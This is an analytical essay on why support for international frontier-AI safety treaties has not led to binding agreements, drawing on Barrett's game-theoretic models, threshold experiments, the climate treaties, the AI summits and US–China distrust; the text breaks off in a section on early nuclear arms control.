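# Why expert and public support for AI safety treaties may not lead to government action

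## From support to a binding treaty, and where AI stands

A binding international agreement, usually a treaty, creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. Governments have used treaties to restrict nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers, politicians and campaigners have called for a similar agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They fear that people will use these systems for cyberattacks or to build weapons, and some also fear that humans will lose control of the systems.

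Majorities in many opinion polls favour international rules, and well-known AI researchers have signed public statements about the danger. In September 2026 the international lawyers Koh and Walton called for urgent legal efforts between states in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for urgent international agreement on keeping AI under human control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

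As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits frontier AI development in the United States or China, where most of the leading developers work. The closest candidate, a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, had not taken effect by September 2026, and China has not signed it. The European Union's AI Act binds American companies that sell in Europe, but it is EU legislation and does not commit the US or Chinese government to anything. Governments working together have mostly produced voluntary commitments, which are public promises by states or companies that create no legal obligation.

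### The steps between concern and a working treaty

Seven things have to happen before support for a treaty changes what anyone may build. A government must take up the issue, adopt a position, negotiate a text with other governments, sign it and ratify it. The treaty must then enter into force, and the parties must comply. The process can fail at any of these steps, often without any supporters changing their minds.

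Whether a government takes up an issue depends heavily on salience, the weight people give that issue against others, as distinct from support, which is the side they take. A voter may tell a pollster that she wants an AI treaty but cast her vote on rents and hospital waiting lists, in which case a minister loses nothing by ignoring her view on AI. Salience can also change quickly among politicians, as it did in Britain in late 2026. AI had been "largely peripheral" for Burnham until a cyberattack and an official warning made it a priority, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). The attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and the warning came from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The two came so close together that nobody can say which of them moved him, and neither is evidence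 of a change in what British voters wanted.

A government that takes up the issue may still decide against a treaty. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" but granted that it had some bad elements and said that "we have to watch it", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current name for AI.) He nonetheless says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" because it would destroy the technology's potential. China's government does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That position concerns where oversight should sit and leaves open what limits Beijing would accept on its own companies.

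Many international bodies decide by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a decision. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, most countries favoured a binding agreement, and that majority was the same size at the end of the week as at the start. The United States and Russia opposed such an agreement. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

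For most modern treaties, a signature records that a state supports the text. Until ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also obliges the signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state takes on the treaty's full obligations only when it ratifies, or formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. Ratification tends to add veto players, meaning anyone whose consent the decision requires. In the United States, for instance, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

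The incentives also change between signing and ratifying. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "Easy to sign, harder to keep"), a 2026 article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to explain why so few governments had ratified the Council of Europe's convention two years after it opened for signature. A government that signs can immediately claim to support the first binding AI treaty, but ratifying it may require a parliamentary decision, agreement among ministries, a legal review and new domestic law. Most of this work comes after the government has received credit for signing, when fewer people are watching.

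A treaty that some states have ratified may still bind none of them, because treaties usually enter into force only after a set number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's convention needs five, including three from the Council's own member states, and in September 2026 it had one, from the European Union. Negotiators sometimes set a stricter condition. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. It has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it, although the great majority of the world's states have.

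The last step is compliance. A state may be tempted to free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself, so parties usually want verification, a way to check what the others are doing. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A treaty on frontier AI would have to deal with the same temptation, and a state that expects others to cheat has a reason to refuse earlier, at the second step.

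Public opinion can influence some of these steps more easily than others. A scare or a campaign can bring AI to a prime minister's attention within days, but it has much less influence on the wording negotiators choose or the timetable of a ratification bill.

### Support for action, for a treaty and for a text

Much of the apparent agreement on AI comes from questions that don't specify a remedy. "Action" is the broadest term for one. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). This is international action on AI, but it is meant to make the signatories' AI industries more secure and doesn't limit what they build. A citizen who wants "governments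 to work together on AI" might consider it a success or irrelevant, and a poll that records only support for action doesn't distinguish between these views.

Support for "a treaty" is narrower, since it means accepting legal obligations and, by implication, some loss of national freedom. But it doesn't specify whether the treaty would ban certain systems or require developers to test them and report the results. It also leaves open whether the treaty would bind only the states that sign or also penalise those that stay out.

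The disagreements become large once people propose specific treaty terms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023. Most of them regulate by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because more compute tends to bring more capability and because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But the thresholds they propose differ by up to a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵.

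The proposals also differ in how they treat models above their compute thresholds. A company could train a model that needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without special oversight under PauseAI's threshold. Trager and colleagues' proposal would regulate that model, while Bilge's would allow only a joint international laboratory to train it and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and her co-authors prefer mandatory audits under a network of national AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. The reviewed authors also disagree about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that it is safe.

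A majority of legislators can favor a treaty in principle even though no specific treaty has majority support. Suppose that 70 of 100 legislators want a treaty, but 30 of them will accept only a strict cap on training and the other 40 will accept only audits. If the remaining 30 legislators oppose both, the cap fails by 30 votes to 70 and the audits fail by 40 to 60. This example assumes that each camp prefers no treaty to the other camp's treaty, which is a strong assumption but not an absurd one. Campaigners may think that a weak treaty would relieve the pressure for a strong one, and moderates may think a cap is worse than the risk. Polls on AI seldom present people with rival treaty texts, so they provide little evidence of how many real supporters would reject the other camp's treaty.

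### What governments have agreed since 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to study the risks together. One result was the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Scholefield and colleagues note that 33 countries contributed to it. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. These promises were voluntary, but they came closer to limiting frontier development than anything the governments signed.

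Later summits dropped the word "safety" from their names. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, and New Delhi hosted an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. The New Delhi declaration had far more signatories than Bletchley's, again including the United States and China, but it focused on access to AI and its use for economic development, and its commitments on risk were weaker.

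In the same period, the United Nations has also created two standing bodies, neither of which can make rules. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The panel is meant to summarise evidence each year without prescribing policy, and its remit excludes military uses. The resolution set the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies belong to the earliest steps towards a treaty, where governments form a shared picture of a problem. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, which suggests that even these early steps are contentious.

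| Instrument | Date | Participants | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Voluntary |
| Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 16 companies at first | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, US, UK, Canada and Japan | Binding on ratifying parties once in force; not in force in September 2026 |
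| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; not the US or UK | Voluntary |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN member states; 40 experts on the panel | Advisory; no power to make rules |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | US and China | Voluntary |
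| Autonomous-weapons mandate | November 2026 | Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Mandate to work on a possible accord by 2028; no binding limits |
| "Manchester Compact" | Proposed November 2026 for a summit in November 2027 | G20: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Proposal only |

Only one row of the table describes a treaty. The US–China arrangement has no enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA reported in mid-November that the channel for serious incidents was not yet working.

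### Four explanations and an opposing case

Observers broadly agree that the process is stuck. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper of March 2026, attributes this to rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and private companies. Each cause has a longer literature, and the different explanations lead to different advice.

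The national-interest explanation is that leaders refuse a binding treaty because they judge that their country would lose more in growth, military strength or independence from limits on AI than it would gain. If so, more petitions will do little. The outcome should change when leaders revise their estimate of these losses and gains, or when someone offers terms that make restraint benefit their country.

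The explanation from rivalry and distrust is that the United States and China might both prefer mutual restraint, but each fears that the other would cheat or use an agreement to get ahead. If this is right, reliable verification and a sense of shared danger should matter most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

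A third account is that a few officials, working under rules that favour objectors, decide what happens to a proposal, and public support has little influence on those officials. If this is right, proposals should move when the forum, the voting rule or the officials change, even if opinion stays the same.

The explanation based on domestic interest groups is that companies with a great deal at stake have more influence on government than a large public that cares only a little. If this is right, the outcome should change when the companies themselves want common rules, or when voters begin to punish politicians for inaction.

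The case against all four is that support does produce treaties when it is strong, organised and lasting, and when experts agree on a remedy governments can afford. On this view, the record on AI is short and the gap between support and action may be mostly delay, so growing attention to the issue and a campaign for one specific text should bring a treaty closer.

These explanations can all be partly true, and a single event rarely distinguishes between them. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Russia and the United States wanted more freedom at Geneva to develop autonomous weapons, which fits the explanation from national interest. But the talks also ran by consensus, and *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) complained that some states had used that rule to obstruct progress, which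 fits the explanation from procedure. Cases that separate the causes are more informative, such as a forum that votes by majority and still cannot bring in the great powers, or a government that reverses its position once inspectors can check its rival.

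## The explanation from national interest

A government may accept every expert warning about the size of the danger from frontier AI and still refuse a treaty. Ministers also have to judge how much of that danger the treaty would remove and what their country would give up for it, and either judgment could be reason enough to refuse.

Suppose ministers put the chance of an AI disaster at 5% and expect it to cost half a year's national income. The treaty on offer would cost 2% of a year's income in lost growth. If the treaty removed the danger, the expected saving would be 2.5% of a year's income, more than the treaty's cost. If it only cut the chance from 5% to 3%, the expected saving would be 1%, and by their own figures the ministers should refuse. Two governments can therefore agree with the experts about the danger and still disagree about the treaty, because they expect it to reduce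 the danger by different amounts.

The main drawback of a strict treaty is that it would delay the benefits of AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If he is even partly right, delaying such systems for several years would leave people to die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have cured. A leader who refuses a treaty for this reason is weighing those deaths against the deaths the treaty might prevent. President Trump made the same argument more bluntly when he complained that global regulation would destroy the technology's potential.

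The argument is strongest against a long ban on frontier training. It is much weaker against a requirement to test models and report the results, which might delay a release by weeks or months. It also assumes that a country can recover from a mistake. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct the policy and gain the benefits later.

### Barrett's model of a self-enforcing agreement

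Free riding gives governments a reason to stay out of a treaty even when its benefits would far outweigh its burdens if everyone joined. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how far this limits membership. Nobody can force a state to join a treaty, so in his account an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

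In a simple model with 100 identical countries, each country that restrains itself gives up c = 10 and provides every country, itself included, with a benefit of b = 3. A country acting alone would give up 10 to gain 3, a net loss of 7, so it does nothing. If all 100 act, each gains 300 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 290.

Suppose the countries can sign a treaty whose members decide together whether to restrain themselves. If k members do so, each member nets kb − c and each outsider nets kb. Three members would each net 9 − 10 = −1, so they would not restrain themselves. Four members would each net 12 − 10 = 2. Four is the smallest k for which kb ≥ c, and membership stops there.

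| Members | Each member nets | A member that leaves would net |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 |
| 100 | 290 | 297 |

The group of four holds together because if one member leaves, the other three no longer find restraint worthwhile and give it up, so the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0. In a group of five, a member that leaves gets 12 instead of 5, because the remaining four continue without it. In any larger group, a leaver likewise gives up a benefit of 3 and avoids a cost of 10. Each of the 96 outsiders therefore gets six times as much as each of the four members, and the world as a whole gets 1,160 out of a possible 29,000, or 4%.

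All 100 countries could threaten to abandon restraint if any of them left. The threat would deter countries from leaving if they believed it, but they would have little reason to. Once one country had left, the other 99 would net 287 each by continuing their restraint and nothing by abandoning it, so they would have every reason to meet again and agree not to carry out the threat. Barrett counts only threats that members would still want to carry out when the time came, which rules out most of the punishments that could hold a large treaty together.

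All 100 governments in this example agree on the danger and know b and c exactly, yet 96 of them stay out of the treaty. More alarming science would make membership even smaller. Suppose a panel of experts convinces every government that restraint is worth twice as much, so that b rises to 6. Two members are then enough to make restraint worthwhile, and a third would do better outside. The stable treaty shrinks from four members to two, even though full cooperation is now worth 590 to each country instead of 290. The free riding would stop only if b rose above c, because each country would then restrain itself without any treaty.

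In Barrett's example at the other extreme, a country's restraint costs it 149 and gives every country 1. A treaty that includes all 150 countries is then stable, and each of them gains 1. He concludes that universal treaties are easiest to sustain when they achieve little.

More law-abiding governments wouldn't solve the problem either. Barrett reruns the analysis on the assumption that members always keep their promises, and in a case like this one membership doesn't change, because international law doesn't oblige any state to join. Different treaty terms would help. A member gains 7 by leaving, so a trade penalty of more than 7 on outsiders would keep every country in once the others had joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals used trade restrictions for this purpose. Payments could work too. A fifth country loses 7 by joining but gives the other 99 countries 297 between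 them, so they could pay it 8 and still gain 289, though each would prefer that another country paid. Other economists have found much larger stable coalitions in models where countries differ and can compensate one another.

The assumption that countries are identical is the model's weakest point for AI, because most frontier developers work in two countries. Suppose only those two matter, with c = 10 and b = 6. A country that acts alone loses 4, but if both act, each gains 2. Neither wants to leave, because the other would then stop too. Barrett finds that two countries can always sustain a deal that benefits them both, provided each can see what the other is doing. The lack of a treaty between the United States and China therefore needs a different explanation from the one that fits 100 carbon emitters. Either at least one of the two thinks restraint is not worthwhile even if the other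 joins, or neither can be sure what the other is doing.

### Known and unknown thresholds

In the worked example, each country's restraint adds the same small amount of safety. Some dangers instead have a threshold. A fishing fleet can take a little more each year until the stock is too small to recover, and then the stock collapses. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people cooperate better when they know where the threshold is.

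The researchers recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, told them nothing about climate change, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost a further sum, the "catastrophe". Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

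In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second version, the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In the third, they knew the loss but were told that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In the fourth, the threshold and the loss were both uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the unknown numbers after everyone had paid. Ten groups played each version.

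| What the players knew | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided it |
| Threshold only | 149 | 156 | All 10 avoided it |
| Loss only | 166 | 77 | None avoided it |
| Neither | 167 | 80 | None avoided it |

The prices explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If a student buys nothing while the other nine buy their shares, she saves €6, but the group misses the threshold and she loses €15.75. Buying her share is therefore in her own interest as long as she trusts the others to buy theirs, which turns the free-rider problem into a coordination problem.

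When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip a group buys beyond the first 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Including the €0.05 payment, that is worth €0.20 to each player. A student who buys an expensive chip therefore pays €1 to get €0.20 back, while the group as a whole gets €2, so individual and group interests conflict as they do for Barrett's 100 countries.

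When the students knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but most bought less than they had pledged. Success was somewhat fragile even in the basic version, where both failures happened because one student in the group bought far less than pledged.

Knowing the threshold doesn't help much if the players can't communicate. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, discusses an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six knew the threshold but were not allowed to communicate. Half of the ten groups missed it, and Barrett thinks the lack of communication was almost certainly the reason. A treaty addresses that problem well because it assigns each country a share of the effort and assures it that the others will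 do theirs. Barrett writes that essentially "nature herself enforces" such an agreement, because any country that defects brings the disaster on itself.

The degree of uncertainty also matters. In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups could cooperate when the range of possible thresholds was small but failed to when it was large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage.

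Nobody knows where the threshold for disaster lies with frontier AI. The compute thresholds in treaty proposals mark where regulation would begin, and nobody has shown that disaster begins at any of them. Well-known expert statements on AI mostly stress how terrible the outcome could be. That corresponds to the size of the loss in the experiment, and uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference to what the students did. If the results carry over to AI, a test that reliably showed when a model could escape its operators' control would help a treaty more than another warning about extinction.

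The experiment's results may not carry over well to AI treaties. The smallest possible loss was €10, so every student knew that the catastrophe was real and worth avoiding. Many of the officials who would have to negotiate an AI treaty doubt that there is a catastrophe to avoid, and no version of the experiment included that doubt. But governments can meet every year and tighten their promises as they learn more, whereas the students bought their chips only once.

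### The climate record

In 1992, governments agreed in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They did not say what level of warming was dangerous or how much any country had to cut its emissions. The United States ratified the convention that year with the Senate's consent, becoming the first industrialised country to do so, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026).

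Five years later, when negotiators were about to set binding cuts, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It said the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind industrialised countries to new cuts unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, set cuts for industrialised countries and none for China or India. President Clinton signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

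The American rejection of Kyoto is the clearest case of a government accepting the science and refusing the treaty. In a speech in June 2001, Bush acknowledged the National Academy of Sciences' finding that human activity was largely responsible for the rise in greenhouse gases, but he still rejected the treaty as unfair and costly. On paper, the senators were willing to act if China and India did, so their first condition was a refusal to let others free ride on American cuts rather than an attempt to free ride themselves. Their second condition was much harder to meet, since almost any deep cut would hurt some part of the economy. Fossil-fuel companies lobbied for the same result, so the vote alone doesn't show whether the senators were protecting the country or an industry.

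The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target and withdrew in December 2012. Barrett concludes that the protocol failed mainly because it had no enforcement mechanism. Canada, for example, broke no rule by leaving.

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments named 2°C of warming as a threshold and backed it with voluntary pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the pledges virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the target, much as their students had promised less than their own goals required. They also warned that countries might not deliver even what they had pledged. Governments did better than the students on this count. In 2020 the UN Environment Programme projected that the G20 countries as a group would beat their pledges for that year, though it called those pledges modest.

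The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a binding treaty, but each country sets its own target for cutting emissions. President Obama joined without a Senate vote, on the grounds that none of the agreement's legal obligations on the United States required one. Nearly every other country joined too. Barrett's model predicts this combination of wide membership and light obligations for a problem as expensive as climate change.

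The United States has since left Paris twice. President Trump withdrew in November 2020, President Biden rejoined in early 2021, and Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice, *United States of America* (2025). Trump also announced in January 2026 that the country would leave the 1992 convention, which no state had done before. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026). As of December 2026, the United States is outside Paris but still a party to the convention. At the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026, an 18-member delegation from the House of Representatives argued for rejoining Paris, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported, but it could not change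 the country's status.

The White House justified both decisions in terms of national interest. E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026) quotes its spokeswoman Taylor Rogers as saying that the Paris Agreement had "wasted hard-earned taxpayer dollars, and stifled economic growth". The administration's statement on leaving the convention and 65 other agreements and bodies accused some of them of promoting "globalist agendas over US priorities", according to Outlook India's *United States Withdraws From UN Climate Convention*. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, argued the opposite in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), saying that the United States helped create the two climate treaties "because they are both entirely in its national interests".

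The explanation fits these withdrawals less well than it fits the Senate vote of 1997. Paris let the United States choose its own target, so leaving freed it from very few legal obligations, although it did remove the expectation that it would contribute money. The American position has also changed with each president since 2016, even though the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming did not reverse every four years. Trump also announced an exit from the UN's climate science panel, so the latest refusal can hardly be described as accepting the science.

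The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that nearly all other governments stayed in the agreement, including Argentina's, whose president, Javier Milei, is an ideological ally of Trump. The article cites an estimate that the American exit will add 0.1°C to the 2.6°C of warming already projected under existing policies by the end of the century. The larger problem is that the remaining members have promised each other so little. In October 2026, Associated Press' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reported that the UN's latest projections were hotter than the previous year's, and that the UN attributed only a small part of the change to the United States.

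### The Paris AI summit

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, but they gave quite different reasons.

Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". This was the national-interest position. Vance expected AI to make America richer and stronger and saw international rules mainly as a threat to that. His speech set out the administration's general view of AI rather than objections to particular clauses.

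The British government complained that the statement was too weak. It said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Some AI safety researchers had a similar objection, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". A government that wanted strict rules on frontier AI could have refused to sign for that reason.

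The statement was also voluntary and set no limits on AI. Signing it would therefore have placed no burden on either country in Barrett's sense, and refusing gave them no chance to benefit from other countries' restraint. The American refusal is better evidence of the direction the administration wanted AI policy to take. A year later, it was willing to sign the New Delhi declaration, which emphasized economic development.

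### What Washington needs from other governments

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States has little to gain from an AI treaty because it needs little from other countries. Most frontier developers are American, and the country controls much of the supply chain for advanced chips. If American politicians wanted to change how companies build or release AI, they could do most of it through state or federal law. Leicht adds that the country has no regulatory standard of its own to export, which removes another possible reason to seek common rules.

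He also thinks a treaty would have major drawbacks. An enforceable treaty would require giving outsiders access to confidential facts about models, such as how much compute was used to train them, and perhaps to the models themselves. Governments increasingly regard these as strategic secrets. Smaller states can't offer much in exchange, and if they push too hard, the leading powers may suspect them of trying to catch up.

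*The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that it is rational for smaller states to hold back from regulating AI, since strict rules might only drive companies elsewhere. It concludes that the actors with the greatest leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. This is roughly what we would expect if the profits of AI go mainly to a few countries while the risks fall on everyone.

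Leicht's essay appears to date from 2025, and later events have qualified it. The supply-chain declaration of November 2026 shows that Washington wants some things from others on AI. But these strengthen its own industry, which fits Leicht's broader point that Washington prefers narrow deals to general rules.

Leicht's claim that domestic law is enough holds only for dangers that start in the United States. Congress can't regulate a laboratory in Shenzhen or Paris, but a dangerous model trained there could still harm Americans. Leicht accepts that national rules alone are unlikely to deal with races between countries or with the misuse of models that anyone can download. His argument describes what American politicians currently want. If they came to fear foreign AI more than foreign inspectors, the same reasoning would lead them to a treaty. He offers the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922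 as a precedent. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little use for more warships.

### A private reason for restraint

Restraint on carbon and restraint on AI differ in who benefits. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air, but nearly all the climate benefit goes to the rest of the world. In the worked example, each country's restraint produces 300 units of benefit, of which the country keeps 3. By contrast, a state that loses control of an AI system in one of its own data centres, or in its own army, would probably be among the first to suffer, so it has a reason to be careful even if other states are not.

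If restraint in Barrett's example also spares each country a private harm worth 5, its effective cost falls from 10 to 5. Two members are then enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and a third country would still rather stay outside. If the private harm is worth 8, the effective cost falls to 2, which is less than the benefit of 3 that each country gets from its own restraint, so all 100 restrain themselves without a treaty. A private reason for restraint therefore doesn't enlarge the treaty, but a strong enough one makes the treaty unnecessary.

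The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if very large climate catastrophes are likely enough, the expected benefit of cutting emissions becomes infinite. Barrett replies that each country should then put its economy on a war footing whether or not others join. No country has done so. Weitzman's result depends on treating losses as unlimited, which the economist Kenneth Arrow thought plainly at odds with how people behave. By the same reasoning, leaders who say that AI might kill everyone should want strict rules at home first, if they believe it and believe that their own developers might be responsible.

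One way to test the free-riding explanation is to look at who would benefit from the measures a government rejects. Free riding can explain why it rejects limits that mostly benefit foreigners, but not why it neglects precautions that mainly protect its own citizens. A government that refuses both may doubt the danger, listen too closely to its companies or fear falling behind a rival. Agreement should be easiest on measures that each government has strong reasons of its own to adopt. The one point of substance on which Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at Shenzhen fits this, because it was human control of military AI and neither leader wants to lose control of his own weapons.

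The private reason for restraint is limited, though, because restraint protects a country only from its own AI. Suppose that each of two countries would lose 50 from a disaster and 10 from restraint, and that either can cause the disaster by racing. If both hold back, each loses only 10. If one holds back alone, it loses 60, more than the 50 it would have lost by racing. Each country should therefore hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and race otherwise, however seriously its leaders take the danger.

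## The explanation from rivalry and distrust

Two rivals that would both gain from restraint may still race, because each fears that the other will cheat, that foreign inspectors will steal its secrets, or that a treaty will leave it permanently weaker. Ideology makes these fears worse, because a government that thinks its rival's political system rests on deceit will expect the rival to deceive it.

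"Distrust" covers several obstacles that have different remedies. A government that worries about relative gains, meaning that a deal would help its rival more than itself, might be satisfied by a different division of the benefits. A government that worries about cheating needs verification. A government that objects to international authority as such may refuse even a fair and verifiable treaty if an international body would run it, but it might accept a direct understanding with its rival.

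### How much trust a treaty needs

In the earlier example, two countries each lose 50 from a disaster and 10 from restraint, and either can cause the disaster by racing. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it loses 60 − 50p on average by holding back and 50 by racing, so it should hold back if p is at least 20%. Governments that feared only the disaster wouldn't need much trust in each other to hold back.

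Governments need far more trust if the winner of a race gains power over the loser. Suppose that a country that holds back while its rival races loses another 40 by falling behind militarily, and that the country racing alone gains 20. The average loss is then 100 − 90p from holding back and 50 − 20p from racing, so a government should hold back only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will too. If a country gained more than 40 by racing alone, each would race whatever it expected the other to do.

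Inspections can reduce the trust required. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a cheating country in time, and the other country then starts racing too, so that both lose 50. The necessary confidence drops from 71% to about 12%. Inspections offer this protection only if they uncover a secret project before it succeeds.

Inspection can also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack. The same problem affects cooperation on safety. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Complex technologies were harder to share than simple ones because they required close technical cooperation, which took a lot of trust because each side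 risked exposing sensitive information. Similarly, an inspector who checked how a company trained a frontier AI model might learn how to train one.

### Gains measured against a rival

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the concern with relative gains as U = V − k(W − V). U is the value a government places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the government minds the gap between the two gains. Suppose a treaty would bring a gain of 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 2, the United States values the treaty at 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and refuses it, despite the absolute gain of 3.

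A side payment of 1 from China would solve this by giving each country 4. But concern about relative gains generally leaves less room for a bargain. If both governments had a k of 0, they would accept any division of the 8 units that gave each of them something. With a k of 2, each would insist on at least 3.2, so each share would have to fall between 3.2 and 4.8.

Nobody can estimate the benefits of an AI treaty precisely. A cap on the size of training runs might preserve the leader's advantage by stopping a follower from building anything better, or it might give the follower time to catch up. The two governments could disagree about which would happen, each concluding that the other had the better deal.

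Another political scientist, Duncan Snidal, showed that relative gains matter most when only two states are involved. With many states, a government that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. Snidal's finding complicates Barrett's result that two countries can always sustain a deal that benefits them both, because having only two main players makes free riding easier to prevent but also makes each more sensitive to what the other gains.

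### The attempt to control atomic energy

Physicists proposed international control of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project, hoping that early openness would prevent an arms race. They rejected the idea in September and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information to the Russians. In June 1945, scientists in Chicago led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make a later agreement harder to reach.

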